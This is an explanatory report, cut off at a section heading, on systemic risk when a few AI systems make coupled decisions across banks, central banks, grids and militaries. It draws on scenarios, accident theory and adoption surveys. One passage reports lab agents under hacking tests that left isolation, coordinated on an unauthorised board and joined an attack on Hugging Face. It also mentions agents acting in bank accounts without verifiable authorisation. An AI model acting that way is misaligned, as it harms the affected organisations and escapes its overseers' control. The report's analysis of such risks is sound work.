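# Concentration of decision-making among a few AI systems run by major financial, technology and military institutions

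## What is the scenario, and what does it assume?

Banks, central banks, grid operators and armed forces all use software that makes or prepares decisions, and some of that software is now artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in AI safety, financial stability and military affairs have asked what would happen if a small number of AI systems made many important decisions and reacted directly to one another, faster than people could follow. One fault or bad reaction might then spread from the markets to the power supply to a military command. Only parts of this arrangement exist today, and people disagree about how far they could become connected and how bad the result could be.

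An invented example illustrates the concern. On a hot afternoon, a large bank's trading system receives a garbled report that a gas pipeline has shut. It sells shares, which pushes prices down, and because it also trades electricity for several power companies, it withdraws their offers to supply power that evening. The central bank's liquidity system, which lends cash to banks against collateral (assets that a bank forfeits if it fails to repay), responds to the fall in prices by requiring more collateral per loan, so banks sell bonds to raise cash and prices fall again. The grid operator's dispatch system, which decides minute by minute which power stations run, now has less supply than it had scheduled, so it cuts off one district to protect the rest. A radar station in that district stops working for forty seconds. A military warning system matches the lost radar, the blackout and the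 market fall to the pattern of an opening cyberattack, raises the alert level and closes a stretch of airspace. The bank's trading system receives news of the closure and sells more shares, eleven minutes after the first report.

None of this has happened. Real radar stations have backup power, and the step from a blackout to a military alert is the most doubtful part of the scenario. The scenario is still worth examining because, after one bad report, every system in it does roughly what its owner built it to do.

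### Delegation, concentration and coupling

The four systems are AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal rather than only answering questions. For example, a chatbot that only lists flights to Rome is not an agent, but one that buys the ticket is. Many newer agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build many applications. The same model may answer an airline's customers and search a law firm's files.

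The story assumes that the institutions have already handed over the decisions. Delegation, the degree to which an institution lets AI decide, has three grades. AI can give advice, as a satnav suggests a turning. It can act within set limits, as cruise control holds a speed that the driver chose. Or it can act autonomously, like a driverless taxi. If all four systems in the story had only given advice, four duty officers would have had to act on it within eleven minutes, and one of them would probably have phoned someone instead.

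The scenario also assumes concentration, which means that many consequential decisions depend on a few systems, suppliers or controllers. Systems are concentrated when a single computer times every traffic light in a city. Suppliers are concentrated when rival shops all rent their card terminals from one company. Control is concentrated when one landlord owns every building on a street, even if a different firm manages each. People often confuse these kinds of concentration, but the difference matters a great deal, and one can easily occur without the others. If a hundred banks each adapt their own copy of one developer's model, there is one supplier, but there are a hundred systems and a hundred boards that can switch them off. If a defence ministry buys models from five developers, there are five suppliers but one controller. A payment system that a thousand banks own jointly is one system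 with many controllers.

American Banker's *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole* reports that the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier warned bank regulators about suppliers in 2026. He argued that if one or a few firms capture the value of AI, they become choke points, and "their terms, prices and outages propagate everywhere at once". Outages are technical failures, but even a perfectly reliable supplier could use its power to impose terms and prices on everyone who depends on it. Regulators can treat such a supplier as a critical third party, which means they oversee it directly because its failure could harm a whole sector.

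Having few suppliers can also create a monoculture, in which many institutions use the same model, or models similar enough to share faults. If every front door on a street has the same lock, a burglar who learns to open one can open them all. The danger is a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail at once from one shared cause. Buying from a second supplier may not help much. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers train their foundation models on largely overlapping data, which could add to the faults the models share. In the story, a bank's system and a warning system derived from the same model might both accept the same garbled report.

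Coupling is a link by which one system's output changes what another system does, with little time or slack between them. Cars travelling two metres apart are much more tightly coupled than cars two hundred metres apart. Coupling makes cascades possible, in which one failure or action triggers further ones, as in a motorway pile-up. It also strengthens herding, in which many actors make the same move at once, as when shoppers buy toilet paper because others are buying it. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when it passes a set limit. On a stock exchange, it pauses trading to give people time to respond, much as a household circuit breaker cuts the current before the wiring burns.

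Delegation, concentration and coupling can each occur alone, and any two can occur without the third. A million automatic garden sprinklers with no dominant maker and no links between them would involve only delegation, though it would be complete. If every economist at every central bank consulted the same model but still made up their own mind, suppliers would be concentrated but delegation would be at its lowest grade. Coupling is far older than AI, as the example of a flooded salt mine below shows. In 2011, as Hammond and colleagues recount, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. This harmless episode involved delegation and coupling without concentration.

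In practice, delegation, coupling and concentration affect one another. Requiring a person to approve every order adds slack, so full delegation tightens coupling even if nobody adds a link. Concentration can reduce risk or increase it. A single system that ran both the power market and the grid would not have to predict what a separate system would do, but no separate system could catch its mistakes.

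### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

The best-known account of how small faults grow into large accidents comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant drew him to the subject, which he wrote about first in an article, *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (1981), and then in a book, *Normal accidents* (1984). He concluded that four failures had combined and the system as a whole had failed, and that neither an engineering failure nor an operator's error explained the accident.

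Perrow's theory rests on two properties. A system is interactively complex if separate failures in it can combine in ways that nobody expected. It is tightly coupled if a process, once begun, must run to its end within a certain time, so nobody can pause it to think. The properties are independent. By the definitions in the 1999 edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. Where both properties are present, Perrow expected accidents sooner or later whatever the operators did, and this is what he meant by "normal". Backups offer less protection than one would hope because, as a *Book Review* at Ohio University points out, the unexpected interactions can reach them too.

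The salt mine accident is the case closest to the story. An oil rig was drilling in Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, above a working mine, and within seven hours the lake had drained, though nobody died. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Normal Accidents*, the people who ran the rig and the mine understood none of the links between them and barely communicated. Afterwards, Texaco and the mining company, Diamond Crystal, blamed each other. No AI was involved, but the owners were separate, and each was competent in its own operation and ignorant of what lay outside it. The story assumes the same about the bank, the central bank, the grid operator and the military command.

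Perrow argued that if such a system could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, society should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or rebuild it with simpler interactions and looser coupling. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, disputed the premise, replying that some organisations run complex and dangerous operations for years with very few serious accidents. They pointed to air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. Their reply is good but perhaps weaker here, because nobody commands a bank, a grid and a foreign army together the way a captain commands a carrier. Work on AI agents has the same limitation. Gradient Institute's *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), which the Australian government commissioned, found that placing several agents in one environment fundamentally changes the risks, but its guidance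 is for organisations that govern that environment.

Perrow's theory is also more useful for identifying where to expect such accidents than for predicting how often they will happen. It gives a reason to look closely at systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, but no probability for this scenario.

### Neither a takeover nor an outage

In the eleven minutes described above, no system is more intelligent than its owners or has a hidden aim, and nobody ends up in charge. The most familiar AI catastrophe is different. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) describes it as a sequence in which an AI becomes far more capable than people, gains a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough superiority to dominate the world completely), and uses it to cause a global disaster.

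Much safety research tries to make a single AI system follow its user's intentions. In an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva argue that this is not enough, because agents that each behave as intended can still produce unwanted results when they interact in large numbers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a related distinction between "decisive" catastrophes, such as a takeover, and "accumulative" ones, in which failures that are not existential on their own build up across several parts of society. Its example of an accumulative catastrophe, however, starts with a devastating AI-driven cyberattack on power grids on three continents, so it is only partly about accidents.

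The risk in this scenario is systemic, meaning that a whole system could break down rather than just one of its members. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the term "systemic risk" to finance, where it meant the possible collapse of an entire market or financial system.

In this scenario, the AI systems keep running and their actions cause the damage, unlike in an ordinary software outage, which can also be systemic but does harm because the software stops. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes a fictional disaster in July 2028 in which an outage leads to this kind of damage. It begins with a minor bug at a major internet provider, much like the real outages of October and November 2025. Companies' agents then rent replacement servers from other cloud firms, whose own agents treat the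 rush as a possible attack and lock out new customers. Other companies switch to servers on their own premises, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Meanwhile, the trading agents of millions of small investors react to one another's trades until the authorities close the stock market.

This is probably the closest published account of the scenario, though it includes no central bank or army, and its big financial institutions have procedures that keep them out of the turmoil. It starts from dependence on one provider, but the trouble then comes from huge numbers of agents of different kinds, which is almost the opposite of a few dominant systems. So variety, the obvious remedy for a common-mode failure, may not work against a cascade.

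### Where the idea comes from

No early publication seems to describe the whole scenario, with firms, central banks, grids and armed forces together. It combines three lines of work. In AI safety, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) treats the interaction of several agents as a separate class of risk, and Critch and Russell (2023) describe such dangers in terms of delegation and who is responsible for it. In financial economics, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe through speed, common data and "strategic complementarities", situations in which an action becomes more advantageous as more people take it, as in a bank run. This result comes from a model, not from an observed crisis. The paper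 also proposes that the authorities build their own AI systems, with direct links to those of private firms, to help calm crises, so the central bank's system in the scenario is close to something that economists recommend.

The military line of research gives the best account of how delegation might increase without anyone choosing the end point. In a fictional passage of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), commanders first ask AI for advice and find it reliable. New weapons then shorten the warning time, and the commanders, fearing a surprise attack, reluctantly hand over more and more control of retaliation, until one attack sets off automated retaliation from both sides. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke examine military AI more generally as a possible contributor to global catastrophe. A few recent works begin to connect the separate lines of research. SIPRI treats the 2010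 crash on the American stock market as a precedent for trouble among agents in infrastructure and defence, and Darius and colleagues describe an imagined electricity grid where trading agents herd and keep prices up. Both still rely on analogy or imagined cases.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues offer a useful way to sort what can go wrong between agents, based on whether anyone wants them to cooperate and whether they have the same goals.

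Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite a shared goal. Researchers demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Each rule is sound on its own, but the pair failed to clear the way in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

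Conflict here means much more than war. It includes any case, such as a lawsuit or overfishing, where agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In an experiment by Piatti and colleagues that the report describes, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the most advanced of the fifteen models kept the resource from collapse in only 54 per cent of cases. Conflict also includes escalation, a move to a more violent or more threatening level, as when two neighbours go from shouting to shoving though both would have preferred to avoid a fight. The models in these two experiments are old by now, and the percentages should not be read as forecasts for current ones, but the way the failures arise does not depend on a particular model.

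Collusion is cooperation that the rest of society does not want. Tacit collusion, the form that matters most for AI, means keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Two petrol stations on opposite corners can do this if each watches the other's posted price and neither undercuts it.

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion bear on different questions. If one institution's AI set off another's, the problem would mostly be miscoordination, since central banks and grid operators both aim for stability, with some conflict where institutions compete for the same cash or electricity. Trading and price-setting could involve collusion that keeps prices too high, or conflict in which everyone rushes to sell first and they all lose. A military crisis is a case of conflict. A global catastrophe could involve all three types, so the safeguards and any assessment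 of the evidence have to cover them all.

The taxonomy does not cover how much institutions already delegate, which is a condition for failure, or who would hold power. Every system could work as intended and still leave a handful of people in control. Hammond and colleagues place shared models under "network effects", one of seven risk factors that can contribute to any of the three types of failure, because a shared fault can affect agents whatever their goals are. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy in February 2025, said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged, a judgement that is now twenty months old.

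## How much do these institutions already let AI decide?

Unlike the bank, central bank, grid operator and military command in the invented story, real institutions let AI act without a person's approval only in some areas. They do this mostly where a single mistake does little harm, as when a bank refuses a card payment. Occasionally they let machines act alone where people would be too slow, as when a warship fires at an incoming missile. For interest rates, large investments, power cuts and air strikes, they mostly use AI for advice and a person still decides, at least formally.

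The evidence is uneven. Several surveys cover finance, but they rely on what firms report about themselves. Most of what outsiders know about the use of AI at energy and technology companies comes from the companies' own accounts of single projects. Armed forces keep much of their use of AI secret.

### Banks and asset managers

Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, told a conference in Frankfurt on 1 October 2026 that only 5 per cent of asset managers, the firms that invest other people's money, gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. According to ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026), she accepted that the share could rise. She also said that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI, which produces text, code or images. According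 to The Brussels Times, she believes most current uses involve limited autonomy.

The 5 per cent figure probably comes from a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, which questioned 131 asset managers worldwide in February and March 2026 and got the same result. Wealth Professional's *Most asset managers are using AI* reports that 55 per cent had built AI into at least one investment process and another 27 per cent were trying it out. Most described it as a tool for automating routine work, assisting staff or analysing investments.

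Five per cent of 131 is six or seven firms, so a few different answers would have changed the result noticeably. The category also covers both AI that sells shares by itself and AI that writes recommendations by itself, which is only giving advice if a person still places the order. The share of these firms whose AI trades alone is therefore probably below 5 per cent. But Mercer counted firms, not the money they manage, and one of those six or seven could manage more than the other firms in the group combined.

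The survey behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found a much higher figure, with 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents reporting active adoption of AI agents, according to a Reuters article that TechCentral (2026) carried in June. This included 29 per cent who were only running pilots and 23 per cent who had moved on to wider use. The same article lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as areas where financial firms already use agents, none of which involves deciding what to buy or sell.

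Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank, or Fed), said on 16 November 2026 that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, but he gave no percentage (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). In June, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly limited autonomous AI to lower-risk operational tasks such as research, though she warned that this could change quickly.

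The most useful survey is one of 118 firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in November 2024, because it counted individual uses of AI as well as firms. Three quarters of the firms already used AI, and nearly half of those users had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The Stack reports that 55 per cent of the uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of these were semi-autonomous, meaning that the AI could make a range of decisions but people handled the critical or ambiguous ones. That would be roughly 13 per cent of all uses. Only 2 per cent were fully autonomous, and most of the models did work of low importance.

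These figures are two years old and predate most of the agents that firms can buy today. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relied on them in 2026, but noted that the two regulators were conducting a new survey. Until its results appear, it is unclear how much the 2 per cent figure has changed.

These numbers can all be true at once. Suppose a bank runs fifty AI applications. One is an agent that sorts customer complaints in a trial at a single office, another is a model that blocks suspicious card payments with nobody checking, and the other forty-eight help staff search, draft and calculate. The bank's fund managers place every trade themselves. In the Cambridge survey, the bank would count as an active adopter of agents, though only at the pilot stage. By the British method, 2 per cent of its uses would be fully autonomous. It would fall outside Lagarde's 5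 per cent, and what Barr said would also be true of it.

Banks and funds have let software place orders by itself for decades, and people don't approve most trades. *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (Cook, 2026) describes traditional trading algorithms as simple rules that run at nanosecond frequencies (billionths of a second) but are rigid, because programmers wrote the rules in advance. Newer systems learn from past trades and can also read text such as news. In both cases, people decide beforehand what the program may trade and how much it may lose, and then mostly watch. Banks and funds had therefore already delegated a high degree of trading authority to software before generative AI arrived, and Barr's statement is about which kind of software has that authority.

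Card fraud detection is an example of AI acting within set limits. A model scores each payment for signs of fraud and can refuse it in well under a second. The bank chooses the score that triggers a refusal, and a customer whose payment fails can call the bank and try again. A bank has good reason to delegate these decisions early, because they are small and reversible, and there are far too many for people to make.

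Payments may be the next area where delegation grows. Breeden said consumers and merchants have so far used shopping agents mainly for recommendations, with people still making the purchase, but technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate the purchase too. Some customers already seem to be letting agents do more than recommend. According to EconoTimes, Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without any authorisation the banks could verify. A bank can therefore have AI agents acting in its accounts even if it never decided to delegate anything.

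The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has proposed that firms require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set threshold. The proposal is not binding, but firms that followed it would keep their agents at the middle grade of delegation. Breeden doubts that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes, which is compatible with the proposal as long as the threshold is high enough for people to keep up with the approvals.

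### Central banks and supervisors

Central banks appear to delegate less to AI than the firms they supervise do. The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Cook, a member of the committee, said in May 2026 that it does not use AI "in developing or setting policy", and she had said the same a year earlier.

Fed staff use AI to prepare material for people to read. One team developed a way to train a small model to sort large amounts of text, such as company filings and news articles, as accurately as a larger model while cutting computing costs by up to 80 per cent. Another project analysed decades of the Beige Book, in which the Fed collects anecdotes from businesses about local conditions, and found that its tone helps to forecast recessions even after allowing for the usual statistics. Economists have time to check such results, and a wrong result does not move any money.

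Agents are at an earlier stage. Staff from the Fed's Board and all twelve regional Reserve Banks recently took part in a "sprint" to try out agents that chose their own methods for analysing financial stability. In Britain, a 2026 review of AI in retail finance recommended that the authorities build and adopt what Family Wealth Report describes as "an AI-enabled agentic supervisory model", but supervisors do not yet work this way.

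An experiment from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own jointly, more closely resembles the liquidity system in the story. Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai described it in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025). Banks settle large payments with one another through accounts at the central bank, and each bank's cash managers decide when to send the payments. A manager who pays too early may leave the bank with nothing for an urgent payment an hour later, but if every manager waits, nobody receives the money they were counting on and the whole system slows down.

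Aldasoro and Desai gave this job to one of ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, without training it for the task. In their prompts, they described how much cash the model had, which payments were waiting and what might happen later in the day, including sudden shortages and urgent payments. They asked it to recommend what to pay and what to hold back. The model kept cash in reserve for possible emergencies, moved urgent payments ahead of routine ones when cash ran short, and balanced speed against the cost of using up its cash, much as a careful human manager would.

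The result suggests that a general-purpose model could do routine cash management, but it is little evidence of how much institutions delegate to AI today. The scenarios were small and tidy, no real money moved, and no other bank's AI was responding to the model's choices. The model was also doing a commercial bank's job, so even complete success would not put AI in charge of a central bank's own lending. No central bank appears to have let AI change its collateral requirements or lend cash by itself, as the AI in the story did. Some economists recommend direct links between the authorities' AI and private firms' AI, but these also remain a proposal.

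### Energy companies and grid operators

A grid operator has to keep supply and demand equal from second to second, and operators automated much of this work long before modern AI. Every few seconds, control software adjusts the output of some power stations to hold the grid's frequency steady. In the American wholesale markets, another program recalculates about every five minutes which stations should run, to find the cheapest mix that the power lines can carry. Although these programs act without human approval, they solve equations that engineers wrote and do not learn from data. Counting them as AI would greatly overstate how much the sector has delegated to AI.

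AI is used mostly for forecasting, before that calculation. Britain's system operator, for example, has worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix on models that use satellite images of clouds to predict solar power over the next few hours. In 2019 Google described a model that predicted the output of its American wind farms 36 hours ahead and recommended how much power to promise for each hour of the following day. Google itself estimated that this raised the value of the wind power by roughly a fifth.

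An engineer who reads a forecast can ignore it, but if the forecast goes straight into the dispatch program, an error can start or stop a power station within minutes unless somebody in the control room notices. So the lowest grade of delegation can become the middle one without any change to the AI. Control-room engineers still have the authority to override the program, and they make the most serious decisions, such as cutting off a district to save the rest of the grid. If the frequency falls too fast, however, automatic relays will disconnect customers before the engineers do.

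AI also helps decide whether and where new power stations may connect to the grid. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, announced in April 2025 that it would work with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, on AI tools to speed up its long queue of applications. Engineers still approve the connections, and unlike in the eleven-minute story, people have months to find a mistake.

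Energy companies have delegated more decisions in power trading than in any other area. At the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, Tesla's Autobidder software decides when to charge, when to sell and at what price, and submits the offers. The market operator's program then decides every five minutes which offers to accept. The battery's owner sets the commercial aims and how much risk to take, but nobody approves each offer. Real software can already manage electricity offers on its own, as the story's trading system does when it withdraws several companies' offers. But there is no documented case of one AI trading both shares and power for several firms, as the story's system does.

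### Military commands

In armed forces, AI has advanced very unevenly across recommending targets, planning operations and using force, so these must be considered separately.

The best-known system for recommending targets is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, which the department began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. The present system combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets identified by its models, and helps staff send a chosen target to a unit that can strike it. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that these models had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said that people checked what the models proposed. Her command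 had also tested software that recommended which weapon to use or the order of attack, and it frequently did worse than people.

Under the three grades this counts as advice, but the system produces it very quickly. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who studied an American army corps that uses the system, reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about twenty people with Maven could do targeting work that had taken some two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour. If the same twenty people made them all, each would have 72 seconds per decision, and the quality of human review would depend on whether anyone can judge a target properly in that time.

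NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that plans and runs the alliance's operations. The purchase took six months from the first statement of requirements, and NATO described it as one of the fastest in its history. NATO said the system would support intelligence, targeting and planning, but did not say it would decide whether to use force. A headquarters that answers to 32 governments would find it hard to give a system that authority.

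In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a planning system. Its AI agents draft possible courses of action and test them in simulations for staff at two American commands, and officers choose among the drafts.

Armed forces have acquired general-purpose models separately. In the summer of 2025 the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop AI agents for military work. In December it opened a platform called GenAI.mil, which first offered Google's Gemini to about three million soldiers, officials and contractors for research, document work and image analysis. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that, according to OpenAI, NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month with OpenAI's tools to help defend allied computer networks. That figure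 measures how much text the models handled, not how many actions they took without a person.

Autonomy is oldest in the firing of weapons. The Phalanx gun, which navies have carried since around 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once the crew switches it to automatic, because the crew would have only seconds to respond. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto any enemy radar it detects transmitting, has been able to attack without approval for each target since about 1990. Both follow fixed rules and contain little that people would now call AI. More recently, some Ukrainian drones have used image recognition to steer themselves over the last few hundred metres when jamming cuts the radio link, but a pilot has usually picked the target first.

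American policy permits such weapons. The relevant directive, last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, but not that a person approve every shot. The limit is stricter for nuclear weapons, as Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The story's warning system, which raised an alert level and closed airspace by itself, falls somewhere between a missile-defence gun and a nuclear command. There is no public evidence that any command has delegated those two decisions to AI.

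### Technology firms

Technology firms supply AI to the other four groups and also delegate a good deal to it themselves. When someone opens a web page, an auction for the advertising space runs in about a tenth of a second. Software bids for the advertisers, who have chosen only a budget and a goal. A wrong bid wastes a fraction of a penny, and nobody could approve bids at that speed, so this work has both of the features that encourage full delegation.

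The cooling of Google's data centres shows how delegation can grow without pressure from a rival or shrinking warning time. In 2016 Google had an AI system that recommended pump and fan settings to operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and by 2018 Google had let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different settings and chose those that would save the most energy within safety limits. A separate control system checked each instruction, and operators could take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent.

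Agents do not always stay within the limits a firm sets. According to ECO, Lagarde mentioned several incidents in 2026 in which agents from AI laboratories broke into the systems of companies and governments, including the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents behind that attack for hacking skills in July and believed it had isolated them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

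OpenAI had not delegated to anyone the decision to attack another company. The three grades describe what an institution permits, and surveys can only count what institutions know they have permitted, so both could understate how much agents decide. It is unknown how often agents make decisions that were not delegated to them outside tests of hacking skills.

### Links between the sectors

There appears to be no documented case of an AI system that makes consequential decisions in one of these sectors responding directly to one that does so in another. A bank that advertises online has a trivial link of this kind, because its bidding software connects to a technology firm's auction, but the link only handles advertisements. The agents that Barr described in customers' accounts come closer, since they were AI from outside the banking sector trying to move through a bank's systems, but he did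 not say that a bank's own AI dealt with them. Power trading has a direct machine-to-machine link between the battery's bidding software and the market operator's program, but both are in the same sector and the operator's program is an ordinary optimiser.

The lack of any public record of such connections is fairly weak evidence that none exist, because firms have no general duty to disclose them and armed forces would not want to. Still, connecting a bank, a central bank, a power grid and a military command would take many engineers and contracts, and it would be surprising if no trace had appeared.

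| Sector | Most autonomous documented use | Human role | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and asset managers | Models refuse card payments; a few asset managers report autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in investment | Staff set limits and handle disputes; people make most investment decisions | Fair: several surveys, but self-reported, with different definitions, and the best British data are from 2024 |
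| Central banks and supervisors | AI sorts text and monitors risks; agents only in trials and simulations | Officials decide policy and lending | Good for American interest rates, where Cook's statement is explicit; thin elsewhere |
| Energy companies and grid operators | Software submits a battery's offers to the power market | Owners set aims and risk; control-room engineers can override dispatch | Fair for single projects, mostly from company accounts; no survey of the whole sector |
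| Military commands | Some weapons attack without approval for each target, mostly under fixed rules; AI recommends targets | Crews switch the weapons on; officers approve the targets that AI recommends | Weak: officials and contractors are the main sources, and much is secret |
| Technology firms | AI controls data-centre cooling and bids in advertising auctions | Engineers set limits and can take over | Mixed: company accounts of normal use, but an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack |

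## Do they rely on the same few models, and would they fail together?

The AI systems in these sectors do not appear to be linked, but many of them depend on the same few companies for chips, data centres and models, so a fault in something they share could make several fail at once. The dependence is clear for chips and data centres, but the figures for models are old and incomplete. It is even less clear whether institutions that share a model would also share its mistakes, because most experiments so far have tested models on exam questions rather than in systems like those a bank or an army uses.

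### From chips to applications

Suppose a bank's staff use an AI assistant to summarise loan files. The assistant is an application, which the bank may have built itself. It sends each request to a foundation model that a developer trained on a vast collection of text. The model runs on specialised chips in a cloud provider's data centre. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide this supply chain into five layers (chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications) and explain why a few firms control some of them.

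Nvidia controls over 90 per cent of the market for AI chips, according to figures from 2023 and 2024. Its graphics chips, originally made for video games, suit AI because they do many calculations at once. Nvidia bundles them with CUDA, the software that most programmers use to run them. Switching to a rival's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code, so few customers switch, even though Nvidia's prices give it gross margins above 70 per cent.

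Amazon, Microsoft and Google have nearly three quarters of the world market for cloud computing. Data centres cost a great deal to build before they earn anything, which keeps small rivals out. Customers who want to leave pay "egress fees" to move their data, and their programs may use features that only their current provider offers.

Training data are less concentrated, but developers are running short of good public text, which gives an advantage to companies that own private text, such as the posts on a social network. There are more than 300 foundation models, but only a handful of firms produce them because training one takes so much money and computing power. Applications are the most competitive layer, although ChatGPT had 60 per cent of the chatbot market in 2024.

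The same large technology companies appear in almost every layer. In 2023 they provided 67 per cent of the money that generative AI start-ups raised. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a "cloud-model-data loop", in which a company with a big cloud can train better models, which attract more users, who supply more data for the next model. OpenAI, which they wrote had to rely exclusively on Microsoft's cloud, has since signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. Investment also links the layers. According to Hans Bentzien's Dow Jones report *Vujcic*, Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in November 2026 that chipmakers and cloud providers may invest in AI laboratories that promise in return to buy their hardware and services.

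The foundation model is the most important layer for the scenario because a fault there can do more than cause an outage. Institutions also have more choice of models than of chips or clouds. Many models are "open-weight", so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. In his lecture slides on AI and the financial system, *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026), Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics says the best of these models, mostly from Chinese laboratories, are months rather than years behind the leading closed models. But he doubts that they offer a way out of the concentration, since their developers train them on much the same data.

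### How far finance depends on the same suppliers

The best figures on suppliers come from the same 2024 British survey that found 2 per cent of AI uses to be fully autonomous. Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) reports that the three largest outside providers accounted for 44 per cent of the third-party models at British financial firms, up from 18 per cent in 2022. For cloud services, the three largest providers' share was 73 per cent.

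The 44 per cent covers only AI from outside suppliers, which provided about a third of the uses that British financial firms reported, so the top three accounted for very roughly 15 per cent of all uses. Foundation models were behind only 17 per cent of uses, and most of the rest were older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score card payments for fraud. But banks often build their own applications on another company's foundation model, so "in-house" AI can still depend on an outside supplier. The shares of uses that come from outside suppliers and from foundation models have probably both grown since 2024.

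The ECB's warnings have become firmer over the same two years. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote that operational and cyber risk might increase if financial firms used the new tools widely and the suppliers were concentrated. In his foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), Vujčić wrote that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" was amplifying operational risk for firms and public authorities. He seems to have meant more than AI, since he had applied the same worry to information and communications technology in general in a speech two days earlier.

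That issue also contains a special study of AI, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), which draws on recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and new research. According to EconoTimes (*ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026), the study found that institutions could face shared risks even when they used AI for different tasks. For example, if a bank used a model to score borrowers and a fund used the same model to manage a portfolio, a fault or an outage at the provider would affect both.

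Weistroffer also wrote that a bank that used no AI could lose money indirectly, if the companies it had lent to all depended on one provider or if AI was disrupting their business. By the study's indicator, a sizeable share of companies were exposed to AI, mostly in information technology and finance. Weistroffer called for better data on who uses what, which suggests that even a central bank knows little about this. The study's survey figures can't simply be added together, because they come from sources that define AI differently and question different groups.

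Ordinary technology failures give some idea of how often problems start with a supplier. *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA, says that about a fifth of cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 originated with outside providers. Attacks and fraud caused a relatively small share of the major incidents, and most of those did little damage. The ECB also saw a benefit in outsourcing, because large providers often have early access to the most capable models and know how to use them for defence. A small bank that left a big provider to reduce concentration might therefore become easier to attack.

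### Suppliers to banks, grids and armies at once

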